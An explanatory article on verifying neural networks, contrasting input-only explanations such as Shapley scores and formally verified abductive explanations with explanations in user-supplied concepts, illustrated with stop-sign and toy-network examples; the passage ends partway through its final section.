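# Verifying neural networks with user-supplied concepts or with inputs alone

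## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what does it mean to verify a model with them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The trained network turns an input (a camera picture, a sentence) into an output (a steering command, a category) through repeated multiplication, addition and a few simple non-linear steps. Reading the weights rarely helps people understand why the network produced a particular output, because there can be a million of them. An explanation of a network is a simpler statement of what its output depends on, either for one input or in general.

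The two kinds of explanation differ in the terms they use. An input-only explanation refers only to the model's inputs, such as pixels or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). An explanation with user-supplied concepts refers to properties that a person has named and defined, such as "red" or "has wheels". The difference matters for verifying a network, which roughly means establishing that it does what it should before it is used to steer a car or read a medical scan.

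### A network that must brake at stop signs

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car. A network f takes the picture from the front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The network must output "decelerate" as soon as a stop sign appears. Suppose the car approaches a junction, f outputs "decelerate", and somebody asks why.

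An explanation in pixels is a set of positions in the picture, such as a patch of a few hundred pixels towards the upper right, together with their values. Some methods score the importance of every pixel and draw the scores as a heat map, or saliency map. A stricter version, the abductive explanation, is a minimal set of pixels whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other pixels take. Both versions apply only to this picture. A person who looks at the patch will see a stop sign, but that label comes from the person and is not part of the explanation.

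An answer in concepts would run "red and octagonal, therefore stop sign", and braking follows from that. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, write it as a rule about a picture x:

red(x) ∧ octagonal(x) ⟹ stop_sign(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The rule mentions no positions or pixel values, so it applies to any picture, provided there is a way to determine whether the picture is red and octagonal. It gives a sufficient condition for a stop sign. Dankworth and colleagues also use necessary conditions, such as "not octagonal, therefore not a stop sign". A network can satisfy one rule while breaking the other. For example, a network that labelled every picture a stop sign would satisfy the first rule but break the second whenever a picture was not octagonal.

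The same rule can serve as an explanation or as a specification, and the two are easy to confuse. An explanation is a claim about how the network arrives at its outputs, whereas a specification states precisely what the network must do, whether or not it does it. Even if a network's outputs always fit the rule, the network might produce them another way, for instance by reading the letters on the sign. Dankworth and colleagues say of their own measurements that the share of cases in which a network complies with a rule does not show that the network uses the rule.

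### Features, concepts and embeddings

An input feature is one of the values that the network receives. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as a list of features, each with its own range of possible values. A particular picture consists of one value for each feature. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 features, because each pixel has three colour values. These features are already part of the network's input, so nobody has to choose them to explain the network.

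A user-supplied concept is a property that a person names and defines, either by collecting labelled examples (pictures with and without octagons) or by describing it in text. The vocabulary is the full set of concepts that an explanation or a specification may mention. Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts for their image classifiers. If "octagonal" is missing from the vocabulary, no explanation will contain it, however much the network depends on octagons.

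That leaves the question of where in the network to look for "red". The input consists of pixel values and the output is a command, so most methods look in between. They split the network into two parts. The encoder turns the picture x into an embedding, which is the list of internal values, or activations, at some intermediate layer. The head turns the embedding into the final output. In symbols,

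f(x) = head(encoder(x))

The split doesn't change the function, and it can be made at different layers. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe one method that works at any layer the user picks and another that always uses the second-to-last layer. The choice can matter because, as Dankworth and colleagues point out, simple visual properties may appear in early layers and fade in later ones.

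A concept detector is any function that indicates whether, or how strongly, a concept is present in an input. Dankworth and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and fit a small linear classifier for each concept to the activations of a hidden layer, with an output between 0 and 1. Other methods represent a concept by a direction in the embedding space, called a concept vector. Xie and colleagues train a separate network g to recognise stop signs directly from the picture, without using the embedding.

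### Checking by a person

"Verification" has two meanings in this literature, and an explanation has to do something different for each. In the everyday sense, to verify an answer is to find out whether it is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the word this way for people who make decisions with advice from an AI system, and argues that an explanation improves their decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the advice.

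The paper's example is a maze. An AI system answers "yes, there is a way through", and the person has to accept or reject the answer. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the system also highlights a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a path. This check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one crosses a wall.

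Most explanations are less convenient than that. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results on people who received AI advice with explanations. In the five cases where the explanation let people check the answer, the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three, the system's advice and stated confidence had the same effect without an explanation. Nearly all of those 24 explanations marked which parts of the input had influenced the output. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, and five is a small number, but the pattern is clear.

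All of this concerns one decision at a time. Somebody may instead want to check whether the model will keep working in places where nobody has tried it. In the stop sign example, a safety driver who reads "red and octagonal" can look through the windscreen for a red octagon and tell whether braking was right, even if the network actually reacted to a pole. An engineer auditing the model needs to know about the pole, and therefore needs faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Fok considers faithfulness largely irrelevant to checking a single decision.

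An experiment recounted by Yeh and colleagues shows how much the kind of explanation can matter to an audit. The researchers took pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed at the bottom, and trained some models that relied on the object and others that relied on the caption. Fifty people then had to say, for one model of each type, whether it relied on the object or the caption. With saliency maps, 52 per cent got it right, about the same as guessing. With scores for the importance of named concepts, they were almost always right. The test suited concepts rather well, since the researchers had planted both possible answers and so knew which concepts to score, while an auditor of a real braking network would not know this in advance.

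### Formal proof

In computer science, verifying a system means proving that it meets a specification. Xie and colleagues stress that a test covers a finite number of inputs, while a proof covers every input in a set that is usually infinite, including inputs nobody has collected.

Two toy networks from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, make the contrast visible. Both take two numbers and return one. One of them computes

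ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

where ReLU, a very common non-linear step, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The specification is that the output equals the larger of the two inputs. A proof takes a few lines. The last two terms always come to x₂. If x₁ is the larger number, the term in front is x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise that term is zero and the total is x₂. So the specification holds for every pair of numbers there is.

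The other network has the same layout but less tidy weights. For the inputs 0 and −10 it returns about 10.06, when the right answer is 0. But it returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so a tester who tried only those pairs might well conclude that it computes the larger number with a small error.

The general form of the problem is this:

for every input x in a set X, property P holds of the network at x

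The set X is the pre-condition and the property P is the post-condition. Some properties compare two inputs, in which case X is a set of pairs. Fairness, for example, requires the network to give the same answer to two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex.

The usual approach is to look for an input in X at which P fails. Xie and colleagues translate the network and the property into one logical formula and pass it to a solver. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. Other tools pass the whole set X through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain all the true values. If everything in the final shape satisfies P, so does every real output. If part of the shape does not, P may still hold, because that part may contain only values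 that the approximation added and the network never outputs.

Bollig shows that an algorithm can always decide, in principle, whether a ReLU network meets a specification made of linear inequalities and logical connectives, but the obstacle is time. At the yearly competition for verification tools, each task consists of a network, a pre-condition, a post-condition and a time limit, and a tool may end with a proof, a counterexample or neither. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

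A formal proof requires every term in an explanation to be a function that a computer can evaluate on the input, which a human reader does not need. Pixels already meet this condition, but "octagonal" meets it only once a detector replaces the word. The explanation doesn't have to be readable for a proof, so it can be a condition on 12,288 colour values.

### Local robustness

In the general form, the braking requirement looks simple. X is the set of all camera pictures with a stop sign in view, and P is "f(x) is decelerate". The trouble lies in writing down X. The simplest verification problem, local robustness, avoids the trouble by building X around a single picture x*:

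if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

Here d measures the distance between two pictures, and the radius ε is a small number. With the most common choice of d, all pixel values may change at once, each by at most ε. The property holds if no such change alters the output. A changed picture that produces a different output is an adversarial example, and such examples are common in networks not trained to resist them.

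The previous year's competition included a traffic sign task. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks for recognising road signs, trained on pictures of German signs in 43 classes. For each network, the task's proposers drew three test pictures at random and set five radii, from 1 to 15. This gives 45 specifications, each with a time limit of up to 480 seconds.

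A proof of one of these guarantees the network's behavior on every picture within the radius, which is far more pictures than anyone could test, but not on a photograph of a different sign. It also doesn't imply that the network is right about x*. If f takes a stop sign for a speed limit, a proof of robustness shows that it will keep doing so under small changes, so people normally start from a picture that the network handles correctly. The formula contains nothing about signs, and it would be the same for a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs.

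Concepts would give the specification something to refer to. With a detector for stop signs, or one for "red" and one for "octagonal", X can be defined as the set of pictures that the detectors flag, which is a definition a computer can use. But a person chose those concepts and the examples that define them, and may have chosen wrongly.

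## How do explanations in terms of inputs alone work, and what do they guarantee?

Input-only explanations avoid that choice, because the features come with the network. There are two families. Feature attribution computes the importance scores that a heat map shows. Abductive and contrastive explanations pick out a set of features and come with a proof. A toy network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, is enough to show the difference:

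f(x) = x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)

An output of 1 means "brake". The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), for which the output is 1.

### Scores for single features

The simplest attribution method, occlusion, replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value (the baseline) and records how far the output falls. With a baseline of 0, x₁ scores 1, because f(0, 1, 1) = 0. x₂ and x₃ each score 0, because the output stays at 1 when only one of them changes. Changing both together turns the output to 0, so someone who read the scores as a list of what matters would be wrong to ignore x₂ and x₃.

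SHAP, a widely used method, approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes in the output when the features are switched from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The toy network's three features can be switched in six orders. Switching x₁ turns the output from 0 to 1 in four of them, and switching x₂ or x₃ does so in one each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three features now get some credit, but the scores still don't show that x₁ and x₂ together are enough to keep the output at 1, while x₂ and x₃ together are not.

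LIME and Integrated Gradients score how much each input feature contributes to the network's output. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, point out that such scores rest on local approximations, sampling or particular assumptions about how inputs change, and therefore carry no guarantee. A guarantee would also have to cover inputs that the method did not evaluate.

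In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and found that some heat-map methods produced nearly the same map as before. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that, for rich enough classes of models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at answering some simple questions about a model's behavior. Some researchers responded by proving properties of the scores. Boetius and colleagues (2026) compute provable bounds on a network's Shapley values, and Anani and colleagues (2025) certify that a pixel's marking stays the same under small changes to the image. These proofs make the scores more dependable, but even a correct Shapley value is an average and doesn't show which features suffice for the output.

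Methods such as Anchors look for a sufficient set of features, but they test it only on samples. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used a verifier to check how often such sets were sufficient for 100 pictures from each of three collections. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25 per cent of the handwritten digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the small photographs. In an example of failure from *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) kept the part of a "keep right" sign that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest of the picture. The network classified the result as "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence.

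### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A formal definition needs a set of inputs that the explanation has to cover. Call it Ω(x). It may contain every possible input or, more often, the inputs in which each feature differs from its value in x by at most ε. A set S of features is sufficient for the output f(x) if

for every x′ in Ω(x): if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any feature from it. Local robustness is the same formula with S, the set of fixed features, empty. So an abductive explanation of a camera picture is a minimal set of pixels that, when held fixed, make the network robust to changes in all the others.

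A contrastive explanation covers the opposite case, the features whose change is enough to alter the output. A set C can alter the output if

there is an x′ in Ω(x) with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

and C is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same. Canizales and colleagues describe the two kinds as answers to two questions, why the prediction is k and how it could become something else.

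Let Ω contain all eight inputs of the toy network. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x₃ is. Fixing only one of them is not enough, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give 0. So {1, 2} is an abductive explanation, and by symmetry so is {1, 3}. The set {2, 3} is not, because (0, 1, 1) gives 0. The contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, because the output turns to 0 if x₁ alone changes or if x₂ and x₃ both change, but not if only x₂ or only x₃ changes.

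An abductive explanation is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being an explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a "minimum" explanation, which has the fewest features possible. For the network "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", again at (1, 1, 1), {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal, but only {1} is minimum. Most methods for neural networks guarantee only a minimal explanation.

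#### Each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Canizales and colleagues use a rule from earlier work by Ignatiev and colleagues that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the toy network, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. A set that hits both needs feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3, so the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both abductive explanations are {1} and, without feature 1, {2, 3}.

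A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. To prove this, first suppose that S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C. Then all of C can vary while S is fixed, and some change to C alters the output, so S is not sufficient. Now suppose that S is not sufficient. Then some input in Ω(x) agrees with x on S but has a different output. Changing the features on which that input differs from x can alter the output, so those features contain a contrastive explanation, and S shares no feature with it. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The same argument works with the roles of sufficient sets and contrastive explanations exchanged.

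The rule also gives a way to find a smallest abductive explanation without trying every set. For the toy network it goes as follows:

1. Start by fixing nothing. A verifier returns the counterexample (0, 1, 1), which yields the contrastive explanation {1}.
2. The smallest set that hits {1} is {1}. With x₁ fixed, the verifier returns (1, 0, 0), which yields {2, 3}.
3. A smallest set that hits both is {1, 2}. With x₁ and x₂ fixed, the verifier proves that the output can't change, and the search ends.

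No sufficient set can be smaller than {1, 2}, because every sufficient set must contain at least one element of each of the two contrastive explanations. But with hundreds of pixels, the number of contrastive explanations can become very large. Wu and colleagues found that this approach often takes too much computation for large models and high-dimensional inputs, so they settled for minimal sets.

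### The deletion procedure

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX, finds one abductive explanation by calling a verifier once per feature. It marks each feature as either free (it may vary) or kept (it belongs to the explanation).

1. Put the features in some order. At the start none is free and none is kept.
2. Take the next feature. Let it vary by up to ε, together with all the features that are already free, and fix every other feature at its value in x.
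3. Call the verifier on this set of inputs.
4. If the verifier proves that the output can't change, the feature becomes free. If it finds a counterexample, the feature is kept, and the system stores the counterexample.
5. After the last feature, the kept features are the explanation.

Here is the run on the toy network in the order x₁, x₂, x₃:

| Feature | Features that vary | Verifier's result | Outcome |
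|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | counterexample (0, 1, 1) | kept |
| x₂ | x₂ | proof of no change | free |
| x₃ | x₂, x₃ | counterexample (1, 0, 0) | kept |

The result is {1, 3}. If the same procedure checks the features in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, it returns {1, 2}. One pass is enough because the set of free features only grows. A counterexample found early remains a counterexample when more features may vary, so a kept feature never becomes unnecessary later. The stored counterexamples are also useful, since each is an input that shows how a kept feature, together with the free ones, can change the output.

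A VeriX explanation is sufficient if every proof the verifier returns is correct. It is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier also always reaches an answer. When the verifier reaches no answer for a feature, VeriX keeps that feature in case it is needed, so the explanation may be larger than necessary.

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST and on 32-by-32-pixel images of the ten most common classes of German traffic signs. The digit network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. With ε at 5 per cent of the brightness scale, its explanations contained an average of 181 of the 784 pixels and took an average of 175 seconds. For a small convolutional network trained on the signs, with ε at 0.5 per cent, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds. On the digit network, a faster verifier that more often fails to reach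 an answer cut the average time to 106 seconds but increased the average explanation size to 331 pixels.

VeriX orders the pixels from least to most sensitive, measured by how much the network's confidence changes when one pixel changes. It uses these attribution scores only to decide which pixels to try first. With a random order, the digit explanations grew from 181 to 294 pixels. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that on a small traffic sign network, explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with an order based on the verifier's bounds. Both sets of explanations carry the same guarantee, but they would probably give a person very different impressions of the network.

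Explanations of digits include many dark background pixels that a person might not point to. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues mark background pixels that rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2, because white strokes there could change the output. Including these pixels is correct under the definition, since the absence of a stroke can matter as much as a stroke, but it makes the explanation harder to read.

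### Fewer and cheaper calls to the verifier

Calling the verifier once per pixel can take a long time, and the calls can't simply run in parallel because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Boumazouza and colleagues explain why testing pixels separately and freeing every one that passes can break the guarantee. In the toy network, x₂ and x₃ each pass when tested alone, but freeing both breaks it.

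FAME frees many features at once by adding up their worst-case effects. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score could exceed the predicted class's score. This bound is negative at the original input if the approximation is good enough. Freeing a feature adds its largest possible contribution to the bound. If the total stays at or below zero for every rival, the whole batch can vary together without any rival overtaking the predicted class. FAME then recomputes the bounds for the smaller problem that remains and repeats the step.

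On a convolutional traffic sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds and returned explanations of 322 features on average. VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, took 185 seconds and returned 338 features. Explanations from FAME alone may not be minimal, because the linear limits are approximate. Adding an exact final pass raised the time to 138 seconds and left the average size unchanged. On a fully connected sign network, FAME with the final pass was about six times as fast as VeriX+ but returned larger explanations, with 333 features instead of 313.

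#### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation each call needs by verifying a smaller network. Many neurons behave almost alike over the inputs in question, for example because they all output values close to 1. The method merges these neurons and adds an error margin large enough to cover every value they could have output. The resulting abstract network returns an interval for each class instead of a single score, and the original network's score always lies inside that interval.

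If the interval for the predicted class lies above all the others, the fixed features are sufficient for the abstract network and therefore for the original one. If the intervals overlap, the method takes a counterexample from the abstract network and runs it through the original. If the original's output also changes, the feature stays in the explanation. If not, the overlap may come from the merging, so the method splits some merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at each refinement, up to the full network if necessary.

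A simplified example from the paper has three input features and two classes, and the network predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the abstract network gives class 2 a score between 31 and 59 and class 1 a score between 12 and 28. The intervals don't overlap, so fixing these two features is enough to guarantee the prediction. With only feature 3 fixed, the intervals are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the result is inconclusive. Refining the abstract network once narrows them to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap. This proves that feature 3 alone is sufficient, without using the full network.

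Without a time limit, the method reaches the same explanation as ordinary deletion if both consider the pixels in the same order. The table gives the average time per picture and the average number of pixels left in the explanation when both methods had to stop early. The time limits were 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 seconds for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 10,000 seconds for traffic signs.

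| Pictures | Time, ordinary deletion | Time, with abstraction | Pixels at the limit, ordinary | Pixels at the limit, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,180 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Even with these savings, nearly three hours is a long time for one traffic sign. The network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers.

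#### How the cost grows with the network

De Palma and colleagues speed up deletion by reusing work between calls. Consecutive calls differ by only one or a few features, so a near-miss from one search for a counterexample is a good place to start the next. On a digit network with 20 non-linear units this cut the average time from 183 to 21 seconds, with explanations of the same size. They then ran the method on much larger digit networks:

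| Non-linear units (roughly) | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 613 s |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 4,447 s |

The rows are not strictly comparable because ε differs, the last row averages only three pictures, and the two larger networks needed a different definition of an explanation. With the usual definition, the verifier ran out of time so often on the largest network that the explanation, though valid, covered more than half the picture. It included 452 pixels for which the verifier had found no counterexample showing that they were needed.

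The new definition separates pixels with a known counterexample from undecided pixels, for which the verifier found neither a counterexample nor a proof. It also lets undecided pixels vary in later verifier calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, 207 pixels then had a counterexample and 249 remained undecided. Fixing both groups still guarantees the output. But a counterexample is weaker evidence that a pixel matters, because it may also depend on changes to undecided pixels. In the paper's small worked example, one feature has a counterexample under the new definition even though the usual definition lets it vary.

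### Networks built so that a smallest explanation is within reach

For a general network, finding a smallest sufficient set can take a number of verifier calls that grows exponentially with the number of features. A neural additive model is a network designed to be simpler. It has a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A neural additive model computes one term from each feature and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each feature can lower the total only through its own term. A verifier bounds how far each term can fall within the allowed range. The method then lets the features vary one by one, starting with the one whose term can fall least, as long as the total cannot drop below zero.

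Suppose the total is 5.5 and the four terms can fall by at most 1, 2, 2 and 5. Freeing the first three features lowers the total by at most 5, so the fourth feature alone is a sufficient set. Ordinary deletion might free the fourth feature first, which can lower the total by 5, and then have to keep the other three. Both sets are minimal, but freeing features in order of how far their terms can fall, starting with the least, always finds the smallest set. After the terms are analyzed separately, which can be done in parallel, the number of verifier calls grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues call the complexity linear, presumably because they also count the work on the separate terms.

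However, an additive model can't express every decision rule. For example, if each of two yes-or-no inputs has its own term, the sum of the terms can't be at least zero exactly when the inputs are equal, because equality depends on both inputs together. Refaeli and colleagues examined models whose terms may depend on several features at once, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). They proved that the difficulty of the general case returns even with a fixed limit on the number of features per term, because one feature can appear in several terms and must take the same value in all of them.

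The paper gives two ways around this problem. The first is to use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which each term may take its own worst value for a shared feature. For example, suppose x₂ is free and appears in two terms. The terms are −2 and 3 if x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the output is safe. The stricter test lets the first term use 0 and the second use 1, which gives −4, so it rejects the set of fixed features. Every set that passes the test is sufficient, but some sufficient sets fail it, so the explanation found may not be the smallest. The second way is to restrict which features interact. If the features fall into small groups and no term spans two groups, the method can treat each group as one unit, and it finds a smallest possible explanation.

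Refaeli and colleagues compared the restricted models and the stricter test with deletion on nine spreadsheet-style data sets, such as loan applications and medical records. The restricted models had smaller explanations on all nine and shorter average times on seven. On HELOC, a set of home credit applications, their explanations used 21 per cent of the features and took about 12 minutes each, while those from deletion used at least 55 per cent and took about 50 minutes. The stricter test was the fastest method on eight data sets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. Neither approach helps with an existing camera network, because developers have to build the model in this form from the start.

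### The choices that remain

These methods need no labelled concepts, but they are not free of human choices. The perturbation range matters most. The toy rule also works for brightness values anywhere between 0 and 1 if the network brakes whenever

4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 4.5 > 0

The sum is 2.5 at (1, 1, 1). Lowering a feature by ε lowers the sum by 4ε, 2ε or ε, depending on the feature. The output is safe as long as the free features together lower the sum by less than 2.5.

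| ε | Largest falls for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 | {1} and {2, 3} |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |

As ε increases, the smallest explanation grows from no features to one and then to two, although the network and the input stay the same. A larger ε can never make it smaller, because a set of features that is sufficient for a wide range is also sufficient for every narrower range inside it.

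The size of an explanation can be very sensitive to ε, the amount each pixel may change. Bassan and colleagues (2025) varied ε for their digit network and found that the average explanation had 59 pixels at 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. On a scale of 255 grey levels, 0.007 is a change of about two levels and 0.012 is about three. Readers can't tell from the highlighted pixels alone which ε was used, and they can't directly compare explanation sizes from papers that used different values. No value is obviously correct. Wu and colleagues note that a small ε can leave nearly every pixel out of the explanation, while a large one lets very few pixels vary, and they suggest drawing the results for many values at once.

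An explanation also depends on what counts as one feature. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, but Bassan and colleagues treat the three colour values of a pixel as one feature, so their explanations contain at most 1,024 features. Coarser groups can change an explanation's content as well as its size. If x₁ and x₂ in the original toy network form one feature, fixing that feature is enough to guarantee the prediction, and x₃ appears in no explanation. If x₂ and x₃ form one feature instead, the only abductive explanation is the whole input. Anchors uses larger patches, which a separate program cuts out of the picture. Wu and colleagues found that strong light behind a traffic sign could spoil these patches, so that part of the explanation fell outside the sign.

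The baseline plays a similar part in attribution. The toy network's Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 with the baseline (0, 0, 0), but 0, 1/2 and 1/2 with the baseline (1, 0, 0). Feature x₁ scores 0 in the second case because the baseline already contains its value, even though x₁ belongs to every abductive explanation. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when ranking pixels for VeriX. They set each pixel to zero for traffic signs, but inverted the brightness for digits because a digit's background is mostly zero already. A poor replacement value can make a VeriX explanation larger but not insufficient, since the verifier checks every pixel that becomes free. A heat map also changes with the baseline, but no verifier checks it.

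## Why can explanations in terms of inputs alone not be checked against high-level properties?

Suppose a verifier has proved that one patch of pixels guarantees the output "decelerate" for one camera picture. An engineer can't conclude from this that the car will brake whenever a stop sign appears. Xie and colleagues argue that nobody can even state that requirement in pixels, because it would mean describing the position, shape, colour and angle of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could write such a description could use it to program a detector without machine learning.

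The argument builds on work by Seshia and Sadigh. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for a module that tells people from other objects, and consider writing one hard and "perhaps even impossible". Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, reach the same point with pedestrians. They write the property with two blanks:

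for every x in ?, ?(f(x))

One blank stands for the set of pictures that contain pedestrians, and the other for the condition on the output, which depends on where the pedestrians are. A program that could extract this information from any picture without mistakes would already have solved the hard part of safe driving.

### Testing the argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The requirement covers every picture with a stop sign in view.
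2. To verify it, somebody has to describe this set of pictures as a condition on pixel values.
3. Such a condition would itself be a stop sign detector.
4. So anyone who could write it would not need a learned detector.

A condition on pixel values that picks out the pictures with a stop sign exists in principle, but people don't know of one that they can be sure is right. There are finitely many colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels (the number has nearly 30,000 digits), so in principle a person could go through them all and list those with a stop sign. A trained detector is also a condition on pixel values, although a very long one. To check whether it is right, somebody has to compare its answers with what people call a stop sign, and people may disagree about a sign half covered in snow or one printed on the side of a bus.

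Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by specifying the whole system instead of the network. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object doesn't mention pictures. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that takes the same approach and uses a simulator to look for violations. But a proof about the car's movements must still link the car's position to the pictures from its camera.

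The weakest step is going from a description of a set of inputs to a detector for it. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) gives the example of pictures taken by a camera above a straight road. A short calculation turns the camera's position and angle into a picture, and the set contains every picture that the allowed positions and angles can produce. This describes the set exactly, but Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether a given picture belongs to it. A network that estimates the position from the picture is therefore still useful.

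The description is possible because the scene contains only a road, three painted lines and a black sky, all with fixed brightness. Describing a stop sign in city traffic would require a model of everything else the camera might see. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for modelling the range of real-world images. So Xie and colleagues are right about what people can do at present, but their argument does not prove impossibility.

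### From one picture to all pictures

The braking requirement covers X, the set of all camera pictures with a stop sign in view, whereas an input-only proof covers a region around one picture. Suppose an engineer takes n pictures from X, x₁ to xₙ, and proves for each that the output stays "decelerate" within a radius ε. Call the regions B₁ to Bₙ. The requirement follows only if

X ⊆ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ

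that is, if every picture of a stop sign lies in at least one of the regions. No verifier can check this, because it would need a definition of X. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the same problem for the set of all inputs that a network will meet in use. That set usually has no precise definition, so specifications replace it with small regions around the training examples.

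The condition is also almost certainly false. If a plain red sign against a plain grey sky moves one pixel to the right, some pixels at its edge change from grey to red, so the new picture lies outside the region unless ε is at least as large as the difference between the two colours. But with an ε that large, every red pixel can turn grey, so the region also contains a picture of an empty sky, and the condition requires the car to brake there too.

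Real changes to a scene alter many pixels together in a regular way. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) criticises the usual pixel regions for not capturing this structure. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives lighting and skid marks on a runway as examples of variation that pixel noise misses.

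Text models have a related problem. Verifiers work on regions of numeric vectors, so sentences must first be converted into vectors. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Most of the proof then covers vectors that don't represent any valid sentence.

### Why a minimal set of pixels does not help

An abductive explanation lets some pixels vary freely, so it can cover a much larger set of pictures than a small region does. But it still starts from one picture, and networks that follow different rules can have the same explanation.

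For example, a camera might have five pixels in a row, each dark (0) or lit (1). An obstacle is two neighbouring lit pixels, and a network must brake for every obstacle. The table compares three networks on the picture (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), on which all three brake.

| The network brakes when | Abductive explanation | Output for (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | Output for (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two neighbouring pixels are lit | {2, 3} | brake | don't brake |
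| any two pixels are lit | {2, 3} | brake | brake |
| pixels 2 and 3 are lit | {2, 3} | don't brake | don't brake |

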